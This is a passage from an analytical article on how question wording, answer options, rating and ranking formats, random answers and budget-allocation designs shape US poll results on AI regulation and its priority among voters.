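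TechNet also left out "don't know", although it had offered that option in the question just before. In February and March 2026, Annenberg asked a similar but plainer question, whether the federal government or state governments should lead on regulating AI. Of its respondents, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were not sure. If the unsure respondents had been forced to choose and had split evenly, the result would have been about 68% to 32%, close to TechNet's 71% to 29%. TechNet may therefore have measured a real preference for federal leadership but hidden the fact that a third of the public has no view.

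The earlier questions in TechNet's poll could have raised support for a national policy too. Just before choosing, respondents were asked how concerned they were that China could be winning the AI race, and whether they agreed that a single national standard was important for keeping the US competitive (69% did). After the choice, TechNet presented a dozen more items, nearly all of which gave reasons to worry about state laws, and then repeated the original question. Support for a national policy rose 4 points to 75%. That is a small increase after so much one-sided material, though the earlier questions may already have had most of the effect.

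Axios (2024) describes TechNet as an industry group, and technology companies would generally find one set of rules easier to follow than 50. In its summary, TechNet gives the 75% figure from the repeated question instead of the original 71%. It also says that the vast majority of Americans think state and local authorities should not set security standards for AI. But the survey asked about "national security standards", which few people would expect a state or a city to set.

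The Institute for Family Studies has warned about the consequences of preemption, and its scholars criticized the ten-year moratorium for failing to protect children and families. The institute's survey question was short and fairly neutral, but it tested the least attractive version of preemption, in which states lose their powers and get nothing in return.

Giving a reason can also change which voters object. During the debate over the ten-year moratorium, Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that led a coalition against it, commissioned a poll of 1,022 voters. The group's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that Republicans opposed the moratorium by 50% to 31%. When the question added that the moratorium could weaken protections for children and teenagers, 68% of Republicans said Congress should not stop states from regulating.

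### The missing middle option

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll included an option that neither November poll had offered, which was to allow states to regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation. Half of voters chose it. Another 20% said states should be allowed to set their own rules, 16% said states should not be allowed to regulate AI, and 14% were not sure.

Someone in the largest group could oppose preemption in the first November poll because Congress had not passed any AI rules to replace the state laws. The same person could choose a single national policy in TechNet's poll because they eventually want one. If everyone in that group answered this way, and people who were unsure split evenly when they had to choose, the June answers would predict the following results.

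| Question | Prediction from June 2026 | Result in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Block states from regulating AI | 16% support, 70% oppose, 14% not sure | 19% support, 57% oppose, 24% not sure |
| National policy or 50 state policies | 73% national, 27% state | 71% national, 29% state |

The match is very good for TechNet and reasonable for the Institute for Family Studies, whose respondents were more often unsure. It doesn't prove that the same people would have answered this way, since the polls had different samples and were seven months apart. Some respondents may have chosen the middle option because it sounded like a safe compromise. In the experiments that Kalton and Schuman reviewed, adding a middle option could greatly increase the share of neutral answers. But this middle option was a distinct policy with a condition attached, so choosing it doesn't mean having no opinion.

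The AI Policy Institute adds the 50% to the 20% and concludes that 70% of voters want states to keep some authority. A supporter of preemption could add the same 50% to the 16% and conclude that 66% want state regulation to end once Congress acts. Both sums are correct, so anyone citing the result in a debate over a bill needs to say whether the bill contains federal rules.

### When "none of the above" wins

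In spring 2025, the research organization RAND surveyed 2,000 US adults about who should control advanced AI. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, report that 78% rated the importance of overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10, and 48% gave it a 10. The question asked about oversight by "a responsible entity", which is hard to object to. In the same survey, 72% gave at least a 6 to the importance of the United States being the world leader in AI.

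At least half of the respondents must have rated both goals that highly, because 78% and 72% add up to 150%. The ratings do not show which goal these people would give up if the two conflicted.

The 72% figure also depends on RAND's cutoff of 6 or more. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that about four in ten Americans considered US leadership in developing AI extremely or very important, and 22% considered it not too important or not at all important. The rest, a little over a third, presumably chose "somewhat important." RAND's 72% probably includes many people who would have chosen that answer in Pew's survey. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) shows that 37% gave a 10, which is much closer to the share who chose Pew's top two answers.

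RAND then asked whom respondents would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the US government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, a foreign government, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above." The most common answer was "none of the above", but more than half of those who chose a form of governance chose one of the two partnerships.

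Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as no opinion, and their statistical analysis gives this some support. People who cared more about US leadership in AI were more likely to name an institution, whichever one it was. For example, each extra point on the leadership scale was associated with about 26% higher odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above." People with household incomes below $50,000 were also less likely than those with higher incomes to name either kind of partnership. One would expect this if many people who chose "none of the above" had not thought much about the subject.

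But someone who distrusts every institution on the list would give the same answer, and RAND offered no separate "don't know" option to tell the two apart. The wording is also a problem because "no oversight necessary" does not really answer a question about who should operate AI companies' systems. A person may want the government to supervise the companies without wanting it to operate their systems.

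Fox News asked a similar question in December 2025 but did not offer "none of the above." When registered voters were asked whom they trusted most to regulate AI, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Another 11% said AI should not be regulated, and only 1% said they did not know. RAND's results suggest that many of these voters would have chosen "none of the above" if they could, so the 28% for the tech industry is not good evidence that those voters trust it to regulate AI.

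People may also want more than one institution involved. In May 2026, Fox News asked about each possible regulator separately, and 85% of voters said the tech industry should have a great deal of or some responsibility for regulating AI. The share was also 85% for the federal government, and it was 81% for state governments.

Gallup found a similar overlap when it asked who should make rules for AI and apparently let people choose several answers. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 54% wanted the government to make rules for private companies and 53% wanted companies to create shared rules. When the AI Policy Institute made people choose between government-led and company-led standards, government-led standards won by 38 points. Some people who chose government-led standards probably also wanted companies to be involved.

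### Safety against innovation

In the May 2026 Fox News forced-choice question, 80% of voters chose protecting the public "even if it slows innovation" and 19% chose promoting innovation. Fewer than 0.5% said they did not know, and the published results do not show how many first answered "both." *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 66% of voters under 30 and 88% of those 65 and over chose protection. Support differed less by party, with 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans choosing protection.

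In Gallup's version of the question, which allowed people to say they were unsure, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted AI to develop as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure.

The majority for safety was the same in both polls, but the share for speed or innovation was 10 points lower in Gallup's, possibly because many people who choose innovation in a strict two-way question are undecided. But Gallup's second option was also more extreme, and "maintain" suggests that safety rules already exist. Only a split-sample experiment that offered "unsure" to half of the respondents could show how much that option matters. For this question, omitting "unsure" does not seem to have created the majority for safety.

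The nonprofit Fathom surveyed 2,036 people in January and February 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Respondents rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, then considered them with costs attached, and finally chose between competing positions. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that attaching costs barely reduced support for trust and accountability. For example, 87% still considered accountability important "even if this creates liability risks for companies."

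That is a weak test, because most respondents do not own AI companies and some may see liability as a benefit. A drawback matters more when it affects respondents or something they value, and they seem to value US leadership in AI.

### Safety against China

Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, in which a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the US might lose its lead to China. The article gives neither the size of the majority nor the exact wording. In a March 2025 survey, the company had found majority support for maintaining America's lead and slowing China's AI development. Swartz concludes that voters hold both priorities and that most choose safety when they have to pick.

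The result was closer when another pollster presented the same conflict as a choice between risks. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited government regulation or imposing strict regulations "that might allow countries like China to become the world leader." Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43% of voters and strict regulation for 33%, while the remaining 24% chose neither. The safety side led by 10 points, compared with 61 in the Fox News question.

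Some of this drop may come from the word "strict" and from asking about risks instead of preferences. But Fathom's results also suggest that national competition divides people more than innovation does. When Fathom mentioned no trade-off, 83% supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, until people understand the risks better. When people had to choose between international coordination on AGI and the US keeping full control of its own path, 49% chose coordination and 41% chose US control. In a separate comparison, support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the US to give up some control.

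The size of the majority for working with other countries depends heavily on the options.

| Source | Options | Cooperation | Against, or going it alone | Other or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Coordinate AI regulations or act independently | 51% | 49% | less than 0.5% |
| Fathom | Coordinate on AGI or keep full US control | 49% | 41% | 10% |
| AI Policy Institute | Support or oppose shared safety standards | 55% | 26% | 19% |
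| Vigers and Lall | Develop AI with many allies, with a few close allies, or independently | 61% (42% + 19%) | 14% | 25% |

These questions are about different kinds of cooperation, so the table can't isolate the effect of format. Still, the Fox News and Gallup polls could easily give a senator opposite impressions. In the Fox News poll, the country looks evenly divided over whether to act alone. In Gallup's, where people could choose to work with only the closest allies, just one in seven wanted the US to develop AI independently. "Other countries" in the Fox News question could include China, which may have put off people who would be willing to coordinate with Britain or Japan.

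### Real and false trade-offs

Two options are a real policy trade-off if choosing more of one means getting less of the other and policymakers could choose either. Required and voluntary review of AI models meet this test, because a law can require companies to submit a given model for government testing or let them decide, but not both. The institute's 65% to 22% result on this choice is therefore more useful to a legislator than the 78% to 8% result against no regulation, although the question behind the 65% to 22% result did not mention any costs of mandatory review.

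Other questions pair two policies that a government could easily adopt together. In September 2025, the Institute for Family Studies asked voters whether Congress should prioritize making AI chatbots safer for children or advancing and subsidizing the AI industry. Voters chose child safety by nine to one. But Congress could pass both bills, and an industry subsidy is unusually easy to reject in favor of child safety. The result might help a committee that had time for only one of the bills, but it does not show that nine in ten voters oppose helping the industry.

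The AI Policy Institute's June poll contains a similar pair. One option was to keep powerful AI away from America's enemies while maintaining the country's strategic advantage, and the other was to give developers the freedom to innovate. Voters chose the first by 71% to 17%. But maintaining that advantage may require innovation, so a voter who wants American companies to move fast could reasonably choose either option.

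Headlines can also create a trade-off that respondents never faced. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations. The article compares support for guardrails with the share of respondents who think it is important for America to lead China in technology. These appear to have been separate questions, so respondents probably did not have to choose between the two.

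Answers are hardest to interpret when the downside stated in the question is a prediction. "Even if it slows innovation" and "even if China takes the lead" describe consequences that experts dispute. Respondents who don't believe the prediction can choose safety without feeling that they are giving anything up. The 80% in the Fox News poll must include some people who would accept slower innovation and others who doubt that regulation would slow it, and the question gives no way to tell them apart. Pollsters could first ask whether respondents expect the rules to have that effect, then report the answers of those who say yes.

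There is some evidence that people can take the drawbacks of regulation seriously and still choose it. In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults about AI proposals under consideration in Congress. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favored all five proposals for regulating AI domestically.

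Asking people to choose between two ways of reaching the same goal avoids much of this problem, because nobody has to reject the goal. In Fathom's survey, 90% considered it important to verify that AI products for children are safe before children use them. But Fathom also found that the public was split between requiring verification before launch and allowing faster release with ongoing monitoring. Someone drafting a law on children's chatbots would learn more from the second question, because they already know that voters want children to be safe.

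## Why does AI regulation seem urgent when rated alone and minor when compared with other issues?

In late September 2026, 91% of US adults in a Quinnipiac University poll considered AI guardrails important. About two weeks later, 35% of adults in a poll by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, counted AI among the most important issues for their vote. More adults counted the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%). EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports the results of both polls.

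AP-NORC's five shares add up to 337%, so respondents could evidently count several issues as most important. When pollsters limit people to one or two issues, very few choose AI. In June 2026, 1% of voters picked AI from Echelon Insights' list of 16 as the biggest issue facing the country, and another 3% picked it as the second biggest.

### AI's place in the polls

The May 2026 Fox News question named no other issue. Balara reports that 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation, and 37% called it very urgent. The combined share was lower among voters under 30, at 69%.

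The Argument asked voters about both the danger of AI and its priority as an issue. Jain reports that 27% of respondents thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not list AI, so only about 2% did both. This means about 7% of those who thought extinction was likely listed AI, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes these shares imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have had little effect on whether a voter listed AI.

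A top-two question gives the same result for a voter who ranks AI third and one who ranks it last, so the "don't care" in that poll's headline overstates what it found about these voters. Some of those who expect extinction may also think it is a century away, or that Congress can do nothing about it.

In December 2025, AP-NORC asked 1,146 adults to list, in their own words, up to five problems they wanted the government to work on in the coming year. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) shows immigration first, at 44%, and taxes tenth, at 13%. AI did not make the top ten, so at most 13% of respondents named it.

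AI also ranked 29th of 39 issues in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck based on surveys from December 2025 to March 2026. The firm, which tests how much political videos raise support for Democrats, says AI had gained more importance over the past year than any other issue. The firm does not explain in the slides how it ranked the issues. It could have averaged ratings, counted first choices or used repeated comparisons, and these methods can rank the same issue quite differently.

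| Poll | What respondents did | Result for AI | Top issue in the same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Said whether AI guardrails were important | 91% | – |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Rated the urgency of AI regulation | 40% extremely urgent, 37% very urgent | – |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Said which issues were among the most important for their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |
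| AP-NORC, December 2025 | Named up to five problems in their own words | 13% at most | Immigration, 44% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Listed their top two issues | 6% | not published |
| Echelon Insights, June 2026 | Picked the biggest and second biggest issue from a list of 16 | 4% | Cost of living, 46% |
| Blue Rose Research, early 2026 | not stated | 29th of 39 | not published |

AI scored about 42 points lower in AP-NORC's October poll, where respondents judged it alongside other issues and as a reason for their vote, than in the Fox News poll. It scored another 29 points lower in The Argument's poll, where respondents could name only two issues. The two-issue limit probably explains less than half of the roughly 70-point gap between Fox News and The Argument. These comparisons are rough, because the polls came months apart and Fox News asked about regulation instead of AI in general.

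### Why single-issue ratings run high

Before the 2024 election, Gallup (2024) asked registered voters how important the candidates' positions on each of 22 issues would be to their vote. The economy was extremely or very important to 90% of them, democracy to 85%, and terrorism and national security to 83%. At least 58% must have given all three issues one of the top two ratings, because the shares who did not do so for each issue (10%, 15% and 17%) add up to 42%.

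The combined 77% for AI regulation is lower than all three, but "urgent" and "important" don't quite mean the same thing, and Fox News did not ask how urgent it was to address inflation or crime. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether 77% is high for a national problem or just what most serious-sounding problems get.

A rating question can show priorities if the pollster asks about many issues on the same scale. Gallup did this again in October 2026, and *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war rated highest. According to EconoTimes, 47% of registered voters rated the situation in Iran extremely important to their vote for Congress, and 30% said the same of data-center construction. Iran rated clearly higher even though nobody had to choose between the two issues. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms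 for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) similarly reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their midterm vote.

Naming AI can also raise concern by itself. In March 2026, 52% of Blue Rose Research's respondents were concerned that they or someone in their family would lose a job in the next year. When the question added "because of artificial intelligence", 56% were concerned. The second share should not be higher, because anyone who fears losing a job to AI also fears losing a job. The added words probably made respondents think of a specific threat that the general question did not bring to mind. The four-point effect is small, but a question about AI regulation alone brings up the same threat without any competing worries.

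Part of the gap also comes from asking about people's votes. An issue can matter greatly to voters without helping them choose between candidates, for instance if both candidates promise the same thing or neither mentions it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports in its headline that 71% prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. This shows which way opinion leans, but almost all of that 71% could still be voting on the cost of living.

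### Do rankings give different answers from ratings?

Survey researchers have compared ratings and rankings for decades, mostly with questions about personal values. The obvious problem with ratings is non-differentiation, or giving all items similar scores. A respondent who wants to finish quickly can click "very important" for every item. Rankings prevent this, but they force a respondent who considers two items equally important to rank one above the other.

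This problem prompted Duane Alwin and Jon Krosnick to publish an influential comparison of rating and ranking in 1985. *Rating versus ranking in a Delphi survey* (Del Grande and Kaczorowski, 2023) cites it among several studies in which the two methods put items in a similar average order. The methods differ more in how answers to different items correlate. In a ranking, moving one item up moves another down, so items that people might value equally look like opposites. If everyone ranked three items at random, the correlation between any two items' positions would be −0.5, even though nobody had expressed a view.

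Ranking questions can produce false conclusions about public opinion on AI policy. Suppose a researcher asks people to rank safety testing, child protection and job protection, and finds that those who rank safety testing high tend to rank job protection low. The format creates a negative relationship of this kind by default, so the result doesn't show that people worried about safety care little about workers. Many of the same people might rate both policies 9 out of 10.

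Most of the early studies gave ratings to one group and rankings to another, so they could not show whether the same person would answer both the same way. *Two of a kind* (Moors, Vriens and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 5,492 members of a Dutch probability panel. Respondents judged 17 aspects of a job, such as good pay, job security and learning new skills. To rate the aspects, they scored each from 1 to 5, and to rank them, they picked the three most important and the least important. Each respondent answered twice, at least two months apart, and was randomly assigned to rate both times, rank both times, or do one and then the other.

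Both methods identified a group that cared most about the work itself, such as using their abilities, and a group that cared most about pay, hours and similar conditions. Many respondents showed similar preferences whichever way they answered, and Moors and colleagues conclude that the two methods agree more than researchers had often thought. The ratings also identified a group that barely distinguished between the 17 aspects, which the ranking task could not show because it made everyone choose. An item's position on the list affected how often people chose it in the ranking task, but the researchers found no such effect in the ratings.

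Moors and colleagues had to adjust for people who rate everything highly to find this agreement. A simple way to do this is to subtract each person's average rating from each of their answers. If a voter rates AI and every other issue a 5, AI's adjusted score is 0. If another voter gives AI a 4 and her ratings average 2.5, AI's adjusted score is +1.5. The second voter gives AI priority over other issues, even though she rates it lower than the first voter does. Moors and colleagues used a statistical model instead of subtraction, partly because each person's subtracted scores always add up to zero, which breaks the assumptions of many standard methods. Subtraction would be a reasonable start for a pollster who only wants to know how AI compares with other issues, but it needs ratings of several issues from the same people.

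Del Grande and Kaczorowski compared rating and ranking in a randomized trial using the Delphi method, in which participants answer several rounds of questionnaires anonymously and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Half of the 36 participants, who were patients and clinicians in Quebec, rated 41 proposals for improving heart care in family practices, and the other half ranked them. Both groups had the same top six, in a slightly different order, but differed on the seventh.

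The disagreement was greatest among proposals of middling importance, as earlier studies had also found. The design may have caused some of it, because participants in the second round ranked proposals within nine themed lists. A strong proposal could therefore rank lower on a strong list than a weaker proposal did on a weak list. With so few participants, some disagreement would also occur by chance.

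Del Grande and Kaczorowski also found that participants considered ranking harder than rating. On a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 7 (very easy), the median score was 4 in the ranking group and 6 in the rating group. Five people dropped out of the ranking group and one out of the rating group, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second round, 78% of the raters wrote down reasons for their judgments, compared with 47% of the rankers.

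This research suggests that the economy would stay at the top if a survey switched from rating all the issues to ranking them, but AI's exact place would be more likely to change. The evidence is indirect because the research is about job values, which tend to fall into a few stable patterns, and views on national issues may be less orderly.

### Open questions and closed lists

In a 1987 article in *Science*, Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott showed how much a list can affect what people call important. They asked some Americans an open question about the most important problem facing the country. Others saw a list of four problems that people rarely mentioned unprompted (the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion and pollution) but could still name something else. About 2% of the first group named one of the four, compared with 60% of the second group.

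Their other experiment asked about the most important national or world events and changes of the past half century. About 1% of people who answered freely mentioned the invention of the computer, while about 30% chose it when it appeared on a list. The people who answered freely were thinking of wars and assassinations, and probably didn't consider the computer unimportant. Those who saw the list could tell from it that an invention counted as an answer.

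The same could easily happen with AI. People asked to name the country's biggest problem are likely to think of familiar answers such as prices, immigration or the president. Seeing AI on a list of options reminds them of it and shows them that it is an acceptable answer. They are less likely to name it if the list leaves it out, even if they can give an answer of their own, because most people choose from the options they see. In Rasmussen Reports' *Midterms 2026* (2026), eight named issues account for 95% of likely voters' answers about the most important issue in the midterms, and AI is not one of them. AI therefore received at most about 5%, but the published summary does not show whether respondents could choose it.

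The right type of question depends on what the survey is for. An open question measures what is already on people's minds, which is useful for judging whether an issue will come up at a town hall. A list measures what people choose after hearing the alternatives, which is closer to a voter's situation during a campaign. The difference may not matter much for the leading issues. Napolitan News Service (2026) reports that economic issues consistently come first in both formats.

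AP-NORC accepted up to five answers to its open question, while Echelon Insights accepted two from its list, so comparing the two polls does not show how much a list increases the share of people who choose AI. A split-sample experiment could measure this by allowing the same number of answers in the open and list versions.

Open questions also require more decisions about how to classify the answers. An answer such as "AI is taking our jobs" could count as AI, as unemployment or as both. AP-NORC used an AI program to classify answers and had a person check the results, while Napolitan News Service uses a tool built on Google's Gemini. Issues that few people mention can also drop out of the published results. In July 2026, Pew asked registered voters which one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about. The chart in Pew Research Center's *Economic issues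 are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) leaves out anything below 4%, so an issue could double from 1.5% to 3% without appearing.

### Splitting and merging issues

Immigration led AP-NORC's list of specific problems at 44%, compared with 22% for general mentions of the economy. But 71% of people named at least one economic problem, such as inflation, taxes or unemployment. Either immigration or the economy could therefore look like the top concern, depending on how AP-NORC grouped the answers. The effect of grouping is even clearer for political problems. At least one appeared in 37% of people's answers, but no single one made the top ten.

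A change in how people describe a problem can also create a false trend. Between December 2024 and December 2025, mentions of inflation fell from 29% to 17%, while mentions of the cost of living rose from 8% to 18%. Some people may have named both, but the most likely explanation is that many were describing the same worry in different words.

The Daily Signal gives a simpler example from a Napolitan News Service poll. The economy led with 24%, followed by foreign policy with 15% and Iran with 14%. Combining foreign policy and Iran into one category produces 29% and moves the economy to second place.

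AI is especially sensitive to this because it overlaps with many other issues. A voter who fears losing her job to AI can pick "jobs and the economy", one who blames data centers for his electricity bill can pick "cost of living", and one who worries about fake videos can pick "the state of democracy". All three were on the Echelon Insights list. Suppose that 8% of voters have an AI-related worry as their top issue, 3% about jobs, 2% about children, 2% about data centers and 1% about catastrophic risks. A single item for "AI and its effects" would get 8% and beat immigration, which was the first choice of 7% in that poll. If the list had a separate item for each worry, none would get more than 3%. If it had a plain "artificial intelligence" item next to "jobs and the economy", the result would depend on which of the two the voters worried about their jobs chose.

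Pollsters have started to merge AI with neighboring subjects. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey of senior congressional staff, combined "Artificial intelligence/data centers" into a single item. Only 6% of the staffers expected it to be among the three most important issues for midterm voters, while 93% expected this of the cost of living. The Argument's figure is also 6%, but the figure here is the share of staffers who made this prediction and does not measure how many voters they thought would name AI.

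Merging categories also raises the shares of issues that compete with AI. In the Echelon Insights poll, 29% chose cost of living first and 10% chose jobs and the economy, for a total of 39%. That is close to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), in which about four in ten midterm voters called the economy the country's most important issue. First choices can be added because each person has only one. Adding the top-two shares, 46% and 23%, would double-count anyone who picked both issues.

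Rankings also depend on the length of the list. An issue ranked 29th of 39 is about three-quarters of the way down, the equivalent of 12th on a list of 16. A longer list with separate items for wages, rent, groceries and gas can push AI down several places even if nobody cares less about it.

### Has AI become a higher priority?

The difference between AI's 6% around the beginning of June 2026 and its 35% in October doesn't show growth, because The Argument asked for two issues and AP-NORC let people count as many as they liked. Only a repeated question can show a trend, preferably with the same list of issues, since a newly added issue takes answers from the old ones.

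Concern about AI seems to be growing. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) describes a September poll in which Americans were more concerned about AI's environmental impact than a year earlier. Blue Rose Research's finding that AI had gained more importance than any other issue also suggests growing concern, but it is harder to interpret without knowing the method. Issues near the bottom of a list often have nearly equal scores, so a small gain can move one up several places. In the Echelon Insights poll, AI was level with drug abuse and taxes at 4%, and the environment was at 6%. With three more points, AI would pass all three but still be 39 points behind the cost of living.

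An issue's priority can also change quickly. When AP-NORC asked an open question about priorities, 2% of people named abortion in 2020, before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, 16% named it in December 2024, and 4% did a year later. Jain also compares AI to abortion, and argues that opinion on AI could move fast once people see its effects in their own lives. If so, a low ranking today is a poor guide to what voters will want after a serious accident.

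This had not happened by the midterms. On Election Day, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News. That left about three in ten for all other issues, including immigration, health care, the Iran war and AI.

### Random answers

Political scientists tested how many people answer ranking questions without thinking. They asked 1,082 American adults, recruited by YouGov, to rank their political party, race, gender and religion by how important each was to their identity. Each person saw the four items in a random order. If everyone had answered carefully, each of the 24 possible ways to rearrange the items shown should have appeared about 4.2% of the time. But 8.8% of respondents left the items in the order shown, and 6.7% exactly reversed them.

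Shuffling spreads such answers evenly over the items, but they stay in the data and pull every result toward what a lottery would produce:

observed share = (1 − *r*) × true share + *r* × chance share

Here *r* is the proportion of random answers, and the true share is the result among people who answered seriously. Suppose 60% of serious respondents put safety testing first among three AI policies, and 30% of all answers are random. The chance share is one in three, so the poll shows 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 33.3% = 52%. A larger sample would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the 8-point error.

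To correct the result, a pollster needs to know *r*. The researchers estimated it by also asking respondents to order a household, a neighborhood, a city or town and a state from smallest to largest. Of the 1,082 respondents, 754 (69.7%) got it right. Some of them must have guessed correctly, because a random answer has a 1 in 24 chance of being right. If everyone who pays attention answers correctly, the share of wrong answers is *r* × 23/24, so *r* is 30.3% ÷ (23/24), or about 31.6%. The pollster can then reverse the formula. In the safety-testing example, where *r* is 30%, (52% − 0.3 × 33.3%) ÷ 0.7 gives the original 60%.

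In the raw data from the identity survey, party seemed to matter about as much to people as race. After the correction, few people put party first, and its average rank was clearly the lowest of the four identities.

The method assumes that people are equally careless in both questions, so the researchers advise placing the questions next to each other and making them look alike. It also counts honest mistakes as random answers. For example, someone who carefully ranked the four places from largest to smallest would raise the estimate of *r* and make the correction too large. Deleting everyone who fails an attention check is worse, because people's attention varies during a survey. The correlation between two such checks in this survey was only 0.25.

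Random answers raise AI's share in most of these polls. When respondents pick two issues from a list of 16, someone who clicks blindly has a 12.5% chance of choosing AI, about three times the 4% it received in the Echelon Insights poll. If 10% of respondents had answered this way, AI's share among the others would be (4% − 1.25%) ÷ 0.9, or about 3%. The proportion can't have been 30%, because every issue would then have received at least 3.75%, and abortion got 2%. Allowing for rounding, abortion's result means that at most about a fifth of respondents answered randomly. Picking two issues is easier than ranking four, which may be why people were more careful.

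Whether a pollster should correct for random answers depends on why people give them. If respondents were distracted, their real priorities may resemble everyone else's, and the corrected figure describes the public better. If they don't care which issue comes first, an even spread represents them fairly, and the raw figure is the right one for the whole public. Many people have hardly considered AI policy, so a good number of respondents probably answer at random because they have no preference.

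### Best-worst scaling

Hardly anyone can carefully rank 39 issues, or even a dozen AI policies. In best-worst scaling, people instead see a series of small sets and mark the most and least important item in each.

A researcher could arrange 13 AI policies, including safety testing, child protection and job protection, in 13 sets of four so that every policy appears in four sets and appears with each of the others exactly once. Randomizing the order of the sets and of the policies within them prevents any policy from benefiting from its position.

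Researchers can put the simple most-minus-least score on a fixed scale by dividing it by the number of times people saw the policy. With 1,000 respondents, safety testing appears 4,000 times. If people mark it most important 1,500 times and least important 300 times, its score is (1,500 − 300) ÷ 4,000 = +0.30. A policy that people always marked most important would score +1, and one they marked most and least important equally often would score 0.

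Researchers often go further and estimate a value *u* for each policy. In the usual model, the probability that a person marks policy *i* as the most important in a set is

*e*<sup>*u<sub>i</sub>*</sup> ÷ (the sum of *e*<sup>*u*</sup> over all policies in the set),

and the probability of marking it least important has the same form with −*u* in place of *u*. If four policies have values of 1, 0, 0 and −1, people will mark them most important about 53%, 20%, 20% and 7% of the time. A computer finds the values that best fit the choices people made. Moors and colleagues used a closely related model for their ranking task, in which people also picked the least important item. Unlike a plain ranking, the values show whether the first policy is far ahead of the second or almost level with it.

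Random answers distort the results less here. Someone who answers at random is as likely to call safety testing the most important policy as the least important, so these answers cancel out on average. With 30% random answers, a true score of +0.30 becomes +0.21. Every score shrinks toward zero by the same proportion, so the policies stay in the same order.

However, respondents must pick a top policy from each set even if they care about none of them, so safety testing could rank first among 13 AI policies without mattering to anyone. To compare AI with other issues, a researcher has to include those issues in the sets, for example by showing safety testing alongside lower drug prices, border security and cheaper housing. None of the polls in the table reports a best-worst result. Blue Rose Research's list of 39 issues is long enough that the firm may have used a similar method. If it published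 the scores along with the ranks, readers could see how far AI was behind the issues above it.

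## What do people do when given a budget to divide?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) found that 70% of the AI researchers surveyed thought AI safety research should have a higher priority than it did. The question did not ask what should have a lower priority in return. A researcher who would move 1% of the field's money to safety and one who would move half of it could give the same answer.

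A budget question asks people to divide money among items. The amounts they give depend on their priorities, but also on each item's price and how finely the pollster splits the list.

### Points, projects and votes

In the simplest design, people divide 100 points or a sum of money among items, and an item's tenth point uses as much of the budget as its first. Pollsters usually report the average, which can hide disagreement. If half the public gives everything to safety testing and the other half gives everything to child protection, the average is 50–50, the same as if everyone split the money evenly.

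In knapsack voting, each project has a fixed cost, and people choose a set that fits under a spending limit. Cities use it in participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a public budget. Participatory value evaluation, a method from the Netherlands, works much the same way, but participants also see the expected effects of each project, so researchers can estimate how much people value those effects.

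Suppose a voter values AI safety testing at 10, child protection at 6 and job protection at 5, and can spend $100 million. A testing laboratory costs $70 million, a child protection program $45 million and a retraining program $50 million. The laboratory would leave too little money for either of the others, so she leaves it out and chooses the other two, which together give her a value of 11 rather than 10. If the laboratory cost $55 million, she would choose it along with child protection, for a total of 16, even though her priorities hadn't changed.

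If the question had let her approve any two projects, she would have picked the laboratory and child protection, which at the original prices cost $15 million more than the limit. Real voters behave similarly. *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (2024) examined 17 participatory budgeting elections in which some people voted in both formats. In most of them, people chose significantly more expensive projects on average when they could approve a set number than when they had to stay within the budget. In two elections, the difference was significant in the opposite direction.

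The paper's explanation is that people who have chosen their favorites often have only enough money left for something cheap. An inexpensive AI literacy campaign could therefore do well in a knapsack vote mainly because it fits the remaining budget. Even so, *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020) found that knapsack votes agreed better than approval votes with people's judgments of which of two projects was better value for money.

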